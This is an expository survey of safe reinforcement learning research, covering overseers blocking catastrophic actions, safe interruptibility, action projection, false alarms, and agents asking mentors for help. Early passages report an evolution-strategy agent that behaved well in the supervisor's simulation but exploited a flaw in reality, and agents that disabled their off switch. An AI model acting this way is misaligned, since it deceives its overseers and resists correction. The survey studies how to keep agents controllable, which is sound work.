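Whenever the agent is in the real world, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort.

All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the same policy. Leaving aside random exploration, the rewards work out as follows:

| Agent | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
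|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |
| What the supervisor wants | reality | complete | complete | 1.8 |

The Q-learning agent explores at random one time in ten, so in about one simulated run in 15 it doesn't exploit the flaw, and the supervisor lets the real agent proceed. These runs are enough for the agent to learn that exploiting the flaw in reality gives a reward of 3. When the supervisor intervenes, the agent records −3 under "abort" and leaves the entry for "exploit" unchanged. It therefore values choosing reality at $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$, but actually receives $0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 1 = -2.6$.

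Empirical Sarsa accounts for the forced aborts when it estimates the value of reality, so it chooses the simulation. The evolution strategy needed far more training but found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. This is a good argument when the supervisor can reliably stop the agent, but with a fallible catastrophe classifier, an agent that never learns to stop proposing a blocked action is a serious problem. Even a classifier that misses only 5 in 100,000 catastrophic actions would let through about 50 in a million attempts.

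Ignoring interventions can also be a mistake. In two gridworlds, Langlois and Everitt tested whether agents would disable their off switch and drink whisky that made their later moves mostly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did the opposite.

The designer can change this by having a Q-learning agent record the action it proposed instead of the one that took effect. The intervention then becomes part of the environment, and the agent learns to take it into account. The lava gridworld works this way, which is why its penalty can discourage the agent from proposing blocked moves. Langlois and Everitt point out that this change is not always possible when the overseer's decision depends on the agent's whole policy.

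### Interruptions that have to fail sometimes

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) had earlier studied a human who sometimes takes over from a learning agent. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the human shuts the robot down and brings it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

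*Safely Interruptible Agents* proves that Q-learning can learn to behave as if no one would ever interrupt it again, and that ordinary Sarsa does not. In the paper's counterexample, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. The agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, for a discounted total of 1.8, or 1 per step by moving to a second state, for a total of 2. If a human interrupts it in the second state at least half the time, and the interrupted step earns 0, the total from moving falls below 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. Virtual Sarsa fixes this by updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the human imposed.

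The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions must sometimes fail. Orseau and Armstrong let the probability of interruption approach 1, but only slowly. In one of their schedules, on the $n$th visit to a state, the agent explores with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ and escapes interruption with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. The agent on the platform has four moves, so its chance of stepping south on the $n$th visit to a ledge square is at least $1/(4n)$. Over a million visits to that square, it would fall at least 3.6 times on average.

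The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to an overseer who must stop a catastrophic action every time. It also doesn't cover many of the agents in the blocking experiments. The agents in Catcher, Pong and Road Runner used policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every policy-search method can be made safe to interrupt. Langlois and Everitt ran one simple policy-gradient algorithm in a single test and found that it behaved differently from all the algorithms they had analysed.

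### What the early experiments compared

In Catcher, where exceeding a speed limit counted as a catastrophe, Abel and colleagues compared an agent that was blocked from speeding with one that could speed but received a large penalty each time. They ran 16 trials of 400,000 actions each. The unblocked agent's total return was about five times worse, although by the end it performed almost as well as the blocked agent.

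Most of that gap probably comes from penalties for speeding early in training, so it shows little about how well either agent learned to catch. The similar performance at the end is better evidence that blocking did no lasting harm. But the speed check used for blocking was exact, so the experiment did not test the effects of false alarms or inconsistent human decisions.

Their second experiment used blocking to speed up learning. A taxi on a 10 by 10 grid had to deliver one passenger to a destination, and the program blocked it from dropping the passenger anywhere else. If the taxi can leave the passenger on any square, there are about 10,000 combinations of taxi and passenger positions. With the block there are only about 300, because the passenger is always at the starting point, in the taxi or at the destination. Q-learning collected more reward with the block. R-MAX, an algorithm that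 assumes actions are highly rewarding until it has tested them, improved greatly. But every blocked action was useless for the task, so the experiment shows only the benefit of correct blocks.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that frequent blocking effectively changes the rules of the Atari games and might make them harder to learn, but they saw no sign that it did. Blocked agents improved faster and scored much higher than agents that could cause catastrophes and were penalised for them. As in Catcher, though, the penalties affect the comparison. A better test of side effects would compare how blocked agents learn with how agents learn without blocks or penalties.

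One observed side effect was that the penalty kept the Space Invaders agent to the left of the first barrier for many episodes. Blocking also ruled out the possible tactic of shooting a slit through a barrier and attacking from behind it. The unblocked agent didn't seem to use this tactic, so losing it didn't hurt performance, but the loss might have hurt a better player.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

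Robots often choose a quantity, such as a speed or a steering angle, rather than one of four moves. The overseer can then replace an unsafe action with any safe one, or project it, which means changing it to the nearest safe action. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that flies in a vertical plane. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unprotected agents kept violating the safety rules even after learning the task.

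Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward in the drone task and required fewer interventions than projection. The random substitutes may have helped the agents explore. Masking may have done worse because this version could allow only a symmetrical range of actions around a fixed centre, which can exclude many safe actions. Both tasks also favour blocking in general, because the state the agent should reach is safe.

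They also tested what the agent should record. Recording the proposed action with a penalty for each intervention worked best for both replacement and projection, and these agents outperformed the average unprotected agent. Recording the executed action helped with projection but made replacement worse. On this evidence, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a poor general rule for replacement when it recommends that the network estimating the value of actions learn from the executed action as well as the proposed one.

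Projection can turn different unsafe actions into the same safe action, a weakness that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose the speed limit is 1 metre per second. Proposals of 1.1 and 5 both become 1, so they earn the same reward. The agent therefore can't learn from the reward that 1.1 was closer to the limit, and it has no incentive to return to the permitted range. Adding a penalty proportional to the square of the correction distinguishes the two proposals. The corrections are 0.1 and 4, so the penalty for proposing 5 is 1,600 times as large.

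A designer can treat projection as part of the environment, or build it into the policy so that the learning algorithm can calculate how each correction changes the action. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same either way. But in four simulated tasks, building projection into the policy caused some training runs to fail when the agent used a deterministic policy. Extra penalties largely solved this. With the penalties, this approach matched or beat treating projection as part of the environment, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

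Penalties did not help in every task. In a navigation task where the shortest route passed close to obstacles, they slightly reduced the performance of agents with random policies. A penalty for getting too close to the limit hurts performance when the best action is right at the limit.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that unmodified safeguards could reduce performance even when the optimal action was safe. Performance dropped most with projection, but adding a training term that discouraged unsafe proposals raised it to the level of training without safeguards.

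*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) shows that if the filter is permissive enough, an agent that learns the best policy with the filter in place gets as much long-run reward as the best safe policy. In tests on simulated robots, filtered agents had no violations and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones. The theorem assumes that the same filter stays on after training, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn as quickly. Permissiveness is the important condition for a learned classifier, because every false alarm blocks a safe action that the best policy might need.

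### The price of false alarms

Let $g$ be the most that an agent loses by taking its second-best action once and behaving optimally afterwards. Suppose false alarms block the best action in a fraction $p$ of the states the agent visits. If it takes the second-best action there and the best action everywhere else, its expected loss on each step is at most $pg$. Over all future steps, the discounted loss is at most

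$$pg(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{pg}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $p$ at 1 percent and $\gamma$ at 0.99, this equals $g$, so false alarms in 1 percent of states reduce the agent's total return by no more than a single second-best move made now. The actual loss may be smaller, because the agent can learn a route that avoids the false alarms.

But $p$ is the fraction of states the agent visits once the blocks are in place, which may differ greatly from the classifier's false alarm rate in a test. Suppose a dark stripe is painted across the platform's only doorway, and the classifier mistakes it for the ledge. The classifier then blocks one safe move in one of the 20 squares.

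From the square next to the door, leaving is worth 10. The second-best move is to step away and come back, which delays the exit by two moves and reduces its value to 8.1, so $g$ is $10 - 8.1 = 1.9$. A designer who assumed $p$ was 1 in 20 would calculate a loss of at most $0.05 \times 1.9 / 0.1 = 0.95$.

The actual loss is 10, because the robot can never leave. If it steps north and back again forever, it meets the false alarm on every second move, and the losses add up to

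$$1.9(1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots) = 10.$$

The classifier would be right about 79 of the platform's 80 state-action pairs, and the robot would never fall, but the robot would also make no deliveries.

The effect can last even after somebody corrects the classifier. If the robot starts with all its estimates at zero and updates them halfway toward each new result, one false alarm with a penalty of 100 lowers its estimate for leaving to −50. Once the doorway is open, each successful exit raises the estimate, first to −20, then to −5, then to 2.5. Until the third exit, the robot prefers its other moves, which it still values at zero, so it leaves only when exploring. If it has a 2.5 percent chance of leaving on each visit to the doorway, three exits take about 120 visits on average.

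Masking would have left the estimate at zero, so the robot could have tried the door as readily as any other move once the door reopened. But the robot would have been just as trapped while the false alarm lasted.

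## Agents moved to environments they were not trained in

If a robot works on only one platform and a false alarm traps it there, somebody will soon notice and can correct the classifier. But a trained robot may later work on a hundred other platforms, with ledges and doorways in new places, where nobody has tested it. *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents and classifiers can recognise a danger from training when it appears in a new environment.

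The agents do all their learning in a simulator, where a first fall does no harm. The overseer's standard, that the agent must not cause a single catastrophe, applies only after training, when the agent gets one attempt at each new environment and learns nothing further. This approach assumes that the simulator contains the same kinds of danger as the real world.

### Lava in a new position

Each environment is a 5 by 5 grid with walls, one lava square and one goal. The agent sees the grid as an image. In the easier setting it sees the whole grid, and in the harder one it sees only the 3 by 3 area around it and uncovers the rest as it moves. It receives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the lava, and nothing if it runs out of time after 50 moves. Entering the lava is a catastrophe, while running out of time is an acceptable failure.

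The rules are the same in every grid, and only the layout varies. Kenton and colleagues drew separate training and test layouts at random from the same distribution, and trained agents on different numbers of layouts, up to 1,000. The main comparison was between four agents:

- A standard DQN agent has no safeguard.
- An ensemble averages the estimates of nine DQN networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights.
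- A DQN agent with a blocker has a catastrophe classifier check each action. If the classifier rejects one, the agent proposes its next-best action, and the run ends if the classifier rejects them all.
- The fourth agent combines the ensemble with the blocker.

The blocker needed no human labels because the simulator recorded which actions led into lava, whereas the Atari classifier had required a researcher to watch for hours. Ending the run when every action looks dangerous also fixes a flaw in the Road Runner system, which always allowed the least dangerous action.

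Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose one network wrongly values a step into lava at 0.9, while the other eight value it at −0.8. The average is −0.61, so an agent using the ensemble avoids a step it would have taken using the first network alone. Kenton and colleagues show a real example. But if most of the networks make the same mistake, averaging preserves it.

The standard agent still entered the lava in some new layouts, even when it was nearly perfect on 1,000 training layouts. The ensemble and the blocker significantly reduced catastrophes, even with very few training layouts, but did not eliminate them. Kenton and colleagues report the rates only as curves, on a scale marked from 0 to 9 percent for the harder setting, so they give no exact figure for the reduction.

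With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with the blocker reached the goal less often than the standard agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have ended some runs early. OATML (2019), the Oxford machine learning group behind the study, later gave a more favourable summary, stating that the safeguards did not reduce the share of layouts solved.

These failures are striking because the task is small. The agent, lava and goal can be arranged in at most 13,800 ways on the 25 squares, ignoring walls, and a one-line rule against stepping onto red squares would prevent every catastrophe. The networks had to learn this rule from examples, and 1,000 layouts were not enough. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in similar gridworlds where agents generalised perfectly, but only after training on 10,000 layouts.

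### A jump that cannot be taken back

The second setting was CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, must reach a coin at the far right, and dies if it touches an obstacle. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can produce as many new levels as they like.

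In CoinRun, OATML trained an ensemble of five agents on different numbers of levels, using PPO, a policy-gradient method. Agents again failed on new levels, for example by falling into lava, but this time averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes. OATML did not test the blocker in CoinRun, so the result does not show how well a classifier would have done.

OATML suspects that averaging fails here because a jump takes several steps. A character can land in lava about five steps after jumping, and it cannot change course in the air. Suppose one agent would clear a pit by taking a long run-up and jumping late, while another would jump early from a different spot. Either plan works, but an ensemble that follows the first agent on one step and the second on the next may jump at the wrong moment. In the gridworld, each move is over before the next begins, so switching between plans does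 less harm.

A blocker that judges only the last action before a catastrophe would probably have struggled too, because by then it is too late to avoid a fatal jump. The classifier would have to recognise the bad take-off about five steps earlier.

### Disagreement as a warning

Although averaging did not prevent catastrophes in CoinRun, the ensemble could still help predict them. Each of the five agents estimates the value of the current state. Estimates of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6 have the same average as estimates of 10, 9, 1, 8 and 2, but the first set has a standard deviation of 0 and the second has one of 3.7. Separately trained networks tend to agree on situations like those in their training data and differ elsewhere, so a large spread suggests that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

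OATML combined the average and the standard deviation into one danger score. If the score passed a threshold, the system predicted a catastrophe within a set number of steps. A real system could call a human when it made that prediction. The researchers tested this on 1,000 new levels, with agents trained on 10 or 200 levels and prediction windows of one or ten steps. They measured how many catastrophes the score caught at each false alarm rate.

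Disagreement improved the predictions most for agents trained on 10 levels, with a one-step window. It helped less with 200 training levels or a ten-step window. Predictions were also much more accurate with the one-step window, with or without disagreement. OATML plots the accuracies as curves and draws only these comparisons from them.

Warnings are less reliable ten steps before a catastrophe than one step before, but a human overseer needs the earlier warning. A warning one step before the character lands in lava is useless if the fatal jump began five steps earlier, whereas a ten-step warning might arrive in time to prevent the jump.

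Even a fairly accurate warning could produce far too many calls. Suppose one step in 500 is followed by a catastrophe within ten steps, and the score flags 90 percent of those steps and 10 percent of all other steps. In 100,000 steps it would give 180 correct warnings and 9,980 false ones, or about 55 false warnings for each correct one.

### Why the two games are hard to compare

It is tempting to conclude that the safeguards stopped working because CoinRun's images are more complicated. But the experiments differed in several other ways:

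| | Gridworld | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Image | a 5 by 5 grid | a platform game with varied levels |
| Time from mistake to catastrophe | one step | about five steps for a jump |
| Learning algorithm | DQN | PPO |
| Ensemble | nine networks | five agents |
| Blocker tested | yes | no |

The comparison shows that success in a small gridworld is poor evidence that a safeguard will work in a richer game, but not how much of the difference is due to the number of pixels or the variety of the scenery. OATML's explanation concerns the delay between an action and its consequences, and the weaker predictions over ten steps support it. A gridworld with icy squares, where the agent slides for five steps, would test delay while keeping the images simple. A version of CoinRun in which the character could turn back in mid-air would test visual variety with less delay.

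### Agents that ask for help too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later studied a different failure in CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random positions. The agent often jumped over the coin and kept running right. It had learned to go to the end of the level, which in training always led to the coin.

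The agent could let a second agent, trained on the new levels, choose its next action. Trinh and colleagues tested five rules for when to hand over control, all based on the agent's uncertainty about its own action. Handing over control improved the agent's results on 1,000 levels, but it mostly happened at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. Handing over at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the help came earlier. A program that looked for unusual images did about as well as random timing.

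The agent's network apparently did not represent the coin, because training had never required it to. Trinh and colleagues also trained two programs on the new levels to decide when to ask for help. The program that saw the screen asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent, and it tended to ask near ledges.

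The result from Trinh and colleagues suggests a weakness in using disagreement among an ensemble of agents as a warning. Five agents trained on the same levels might all ignore the coin, in which case they would not disagree. However, Trinh and colleagues did not test an ensemble, and missing a coin is not a catastrophe.

Asking for help at random also did well outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and in several, asking at random with a well-chosen frequency beat more sophisticated methods. Each method's score was the reward it earned minus a penalty for using the expert's time, so a method could score well and still allow rare disasters.

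### New patients and new roads

Kenton and colleagues drew their test layouts from the same distribution as the training layouts, which is the mildest kind of change. Recent studies also test harsher ones. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some agents are tested on new target speeds within the training range, while others train with goals and obstacles near the centre of a map and are tested with both near the edges. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two kinds of test, with 100 new tasks for each. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) sets physical parameters outside the training range and adds obstacles.

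The change can also be hidden from the agent. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Patients respond differently to the same dose, and the agent cannot observe why. The researchers tested eight algorithms designed to keep expected harm below a limit. They trained each agent on one patient and then tested it on patients it had never treated.

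Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient's blood glucose in the healthy range 83 to 89 percent of the time. For new patients this fell to between 74 and 78 percent, below the required 80 percent. The eighth stayed below 40 percent for both the training patient and new patients. Training on a single patient is an extreme case of having too few training environments, so training on more patients might narrow the gap.

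Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts how each proposed treatment will affect the patient's glucose over the next two hours. The shield uses recent readings to adapt its predictions to the patient, and it makes the algorithm less likely to choose treatments that look dangerous. In type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range by about 14 percentage points for the two algorithms that benefited most, one of which reached 95 percent. The gains were smaller in other groups, and two of the weakest algorithms did slightly worse with the shield in type 1 patients.

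Even at 95 percent, glucose is outside the healthy range for an average of 72 minutes a day. The shield also stops checking predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 milligrams per decilitre, although the clinical limit for low glucose is 70. Kwon and colleagues turned off the check in that zone because small prediction errors caused repeated unnecessary corrections. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

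Treatments that pass the check also have a proven safety guarantee. If the predictor overestimates the patient's glucose by more than the safety margin with probability at most $\alpha$, then glucose drops below the limit during the forecast period with probability at most $\alpha$. The guarantee therefore requires the predictor, rather than the agent, to generalise to the new patient. The risk also accumulates over repeated forecasts. With $\alpha$ at 1 percent and 84 independent two-hour forecasts in a week, the guaranteed chance of staying above the limit all week is only $0.99^{84}$, or 43 percent.

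In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested driving agents on new roads. During training, an existing vision-language model, which compares images with written descriptions, rated how dangerous each camera image looked. High ratings increased the penalty for collisions. In 100 test runs on new roads of medium difficulty, the share that ended in catastrophe fell from 41 to 26 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the reduction: 5 to 26 percentage points). There was no such improvement on the easy or hard roads.

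A run counted as catastrophic only if its total cost was more than four times the permitted amount, so the other 74 percent of runs may still have included collisions. An overseer who would accept no collisions would need a much stricter test.

Tetteh and Fleming also found two ways such tests can mislead. In a racing task, one established method looked safe because it hardly drove. Its average cost was 22.8, below the limit of 25, but it scored only 0.2 for driving, compared with about 64 for several other agents. The road simulator, meanwhile, provides only 100 different scenarios by default, and with the seeds they used, some of the supposedly new test roads were ones the agents had trained on. They fixed this by raising the number of scenarios to 10,000.

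## Asking for help in unfamiliar states: what can be proved

The CoinRun agent that could ask for help usually asked after it had passed the coin, because nothing guaranteed that its uncertainty would rise at the right moment. Learning theorists have studied the conditions under which an agent provably asks in time, and how many questions it needs to ask.

The proofs assume a mentor, a supervisor who shows the action they would take whenever the agent asks. A mentor doesn't have to watch the agent, whereas the overseer in the Atari experiments had to see every frame. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out another advantage of using a mentor. An overseer may not recognise that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. The drawback is that nobody stops an agent that fails to ask.

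### Why the agent needs somebody to ask

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a two-state example of the problem. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. In a second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell the environments apart until it acts, so any algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

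Theorists measure this failure by regret, the reward a reference policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collects. The reference is usually the best possible policy. A learning algorithm normally counts as successful if its average regret per step approaches zero over time. In the example, an agent that picks the wrong action loses 1 on every later step, so its average regret never approaches zero.

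Most proofs about reinforcement learning avoid the difficulty by assuming that there are no traps or that somebody regularly resets the agent. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for resets eventually enter every trap they encounter. With a mentor, the agent can solve the two-state example by asking a single question. In a larger environment, the agent must work out where to ask again.

### Environments with finitely many states

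Kosoy's agent can leave any move to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap, and must have at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action. The agent starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
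2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it goes ahead, because an adviser who never enters traps would not consider an action that leads to one.
3. If any hypothesis rules the action out, it leaves the move to the adviser.
4. It updates its beliefs after each observation and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

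The agent can still enter a trap if it drops the true hypothesis by bad luck, but a low threshold makes this unlikely. Because the adviser needs to take the best action only occasionally, the agent can perform much better than the adviser.

Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegated moves no faster than $H^{1/4}$. If $H$ is 100 million, these powers are 1,000,000 and 100. But both bounds contain a factor of $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for a list of 100 hypotheses. The regret bound is then a billion, which is more than the agent could lose. Even ignoring the remaining constants, $H$ would have to exceed $10^{12}$ for the bound to fall below the largest possible loss.

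In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) instead let the agent specify a policy and request a record of what would happen if somebody followed it. Over $T$ steps, their regret measure grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and the number of requested steps only as $\log T$. For a million steps, leaving out constants, that is 1,000 and 14. However, the result depends on how bad an irreversible action can be, so both numbers can grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

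### Learners that must never be wrong

In a finite environment, an agent could ask for help once in every state and remember the answers. The robot on the loading platform would need to ask at most 20 questions. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) treats this as the simplest case of a general problem. As under Rivest and Sloan's standard, the learner must never be wrong but may answer "I don't know". Here an opponent chooses the inputs, and the learner is told the right answer each time it abstains. The difficulty of a problem is the number of times the learner may have to abstain.

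Some knowledge of the rule can greatly reduce the number of questions. In one published example, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever they are present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With 20 regulars, there are about a million possible groups to memorise. But there are only 380 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, and the outcome after each abstention rules out at least one possibility, so the learner abstains at most 380 times.

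In other problems, a ban on mistakes can force the learner to abstain extremely often. Suppose a robot has 40 yes-or-no sensors, and a move is safe only if every sensor in some unknown subset reads "yes". A learner that may make mistakes can treat every doubtful move as unsafe. It then makes at most 41 mistakes, all of them false alarms, provided somebody corrects each one. A learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain on the order of $2^{20}$ (about a million) times. This is a lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid it.

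*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) analyses the range between these extremes. For any finite set of candidate rules, it gives an inefficient algorithm that abstains as rarely as possible while making no more than a fixed number of mistakes. Limiting the number of mistakes offers little protection if any one of them could be fatal, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell also limit how much risk each mistake can add.

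### A product of probabilities

In their model, the agent sees an input $x_t$ at each step, such as its position. It either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is therefore the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

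The agent never observes these payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's product on the same inputs. The goal is for total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, which is much stricter than the usual goal that average regret approach zero. If total regret grew as $\sqrt{T}$, average regret would still approach zero, but an agent could make 1,000 fatal mistakes in a million steps.

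The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to states it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, then for some constant $L$ and any two inputs,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Copying what the mentor did in a similar state is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current state, and the possible difference in safety shrinks as the two states get closer.

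Whether this holds can depend on how careful the mentor is. The earlier robot moves half a metre at a time, so a step south is fatal within 50 cm of the ledge. A mentor who steps south whenever it is safe will do so from 50.1 cm, but a robot that copies this from 49.9 cm, only 2 mm away, will fall. Such pairs of positions can be arbitrarily close, so no value of $L$ is large enough. If the mentor steps south only from 60 cm or more, every position where copying that step would be fatal is at least 10 cm from where the mentor took it, and $L = 10$ per metre is enough.

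### Why some mentors are too complicated to learn from

Even with local generalisation, no algorithm can succeed with every possible mentor unless it keeps asking at a constant rate. Plaut and colleagues prove this by constructing a family of environments in which inputs fall at random between 0 and 1 and there are two actions:

1. Divide the interval into $f$ equal sections, and toss a coin for each one to decide which action is safe there.
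2. Give the safe action a payoff of 1. Let the payoff of the other action fall from 1 at the edges of the section to $1 - L/(2f)$ in the middle, at a slope of $L$.
3. Let the mentor always take the safe action, so the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

Both actions are harmless at the boundaries, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer in one section therefore provides no information about the other sections. In a section where the agent never asks, it can only guess, and is wrong half the time on average.

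The number of sections must be neither too large nor too small. If there are as many sections as steps, a wrong guess does so little harm that with $L = 1$ even an agent that is wrong every time has a better than 60 percent chance of surviving. If there are fewer sections than questions, the agent can ask in every section. The proof uses $f = \sqrt{qT}$, where $q$ is roughly the number of questions, so that most sections go without a question and each wrong guess does enough harm for the total to matter.

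Suppose an agent asks $T^{2/3}$ questions and $L$ is 1. A wrong guess adds an average risk of $1/(4f)$, which gives roughly these results:

| Steps | Questions | Sections | Agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 32% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 32 million | 2% |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 10 billion | 4 in a million |

The mentor's chance is 100 percent throughout. The same eventually happens whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, even if the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

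The construction requires a more complicated mentor for longer runs, because the number of sections grows with the length of the run. An agent could still do well if the mentor's policy is simple. The theorem shows that a general guarantee has to limit the mentor's complexity in some way.

### Two measures of complexity

Learning theory has two standard measures for this. The VC dimension of a class of two-action policies is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. One such class contains the rule "step south only if the ledge is at least $c$ away" for every value of $c$. For two positions, no value of $c$ allows the step from the nearer one and forbids it from the farther one. The class can produce both answers for one position but not all four patterns for two, so its VC dimension is 1. In the impossibility proof, every pattern over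 the $f$ sections is possible, so the VC dimension is $f$, which grows without limit.

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on any learner by choosing each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers. It is infinite for the cut-off rule, because the opponent can always ask about the middle of the range where $c$ might still lie and declare the learner's answer wrong.

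Plaut and colleagues' positive result holds if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. It also holds if the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region, which prevents an opponent from homing in on the cut-off.

### Asking when the nearest relevant answer is too far away

The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a test for unfamiliar states:

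1. It replaces the policy class with a finite list of candidates that approximates it, and gives each candidate the same weight.
2. At randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
3. At each other step, it picks a candidate at random according to the weights, and notes the action that the candidate proposes.
4. It searches its stored answers for the nearest state in which the mentor took that same action. If that state is farther away than a threshold, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

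The search must cover only answers with the same action. Suppose the robot proposes to step south, and the threshold is 5 cm. An answer 2 cm away where the mentor went west is no evidence that south is safe, so if the nearest "south" answer is 40 cm away, the robot asks for help.

The learning method keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance test limits the extra risk from each mistake to $L$ times the threshold. Over a million steps in one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, the method makes about 100 mistakes and the threshold is 0.0001. The total extra risk is then about $100 \times 0.0001 \times L$, or 1 percent if $L$ is 1. The agent asks for help about 100,000 times, or on 10 percent of the steps.

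For a longer run, the designer sets a smaller threshold. The agent then asks more questions in total, but on a smaller share of its steps, and its total extra risk is lower.

### When actions change what comes next

This first result compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, and avoiding catastrophe is the only goal. A real agent also has a task to do, and its actions affect which states it reaches. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the same point about software agents, arguing that an early irreversible action, such as deleting a record or sending a message, can limit every later correction.

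*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the method to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. It compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and each follows its own trajectory. Some earlier definitions compare the two only from the agent's current state. By that standard, a robot lying at the bottom of the ledge counts as performing perfectly, because no action would help it.

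The extension hardly changes the algorithm. Local generalisation now also has to hold for transitions, so that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. The proof splits regret into the part that comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent visits, and the part that comes from visiting worse states than the mentor would have reached.

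The second part, the loss from reaching worse states, is small per step, even though one mistake can affect the rest of the run. Each copied action shifts the probabilities of later states only slightly, and the earlier result keeps the sum of these shifts small. If the total shift is 1 percent over a million steps, and each step is worth at most 1, the agent loses at most about 10,000 this way. As $T$ grows, the total shift approaches zero, and so does the average loss per step.

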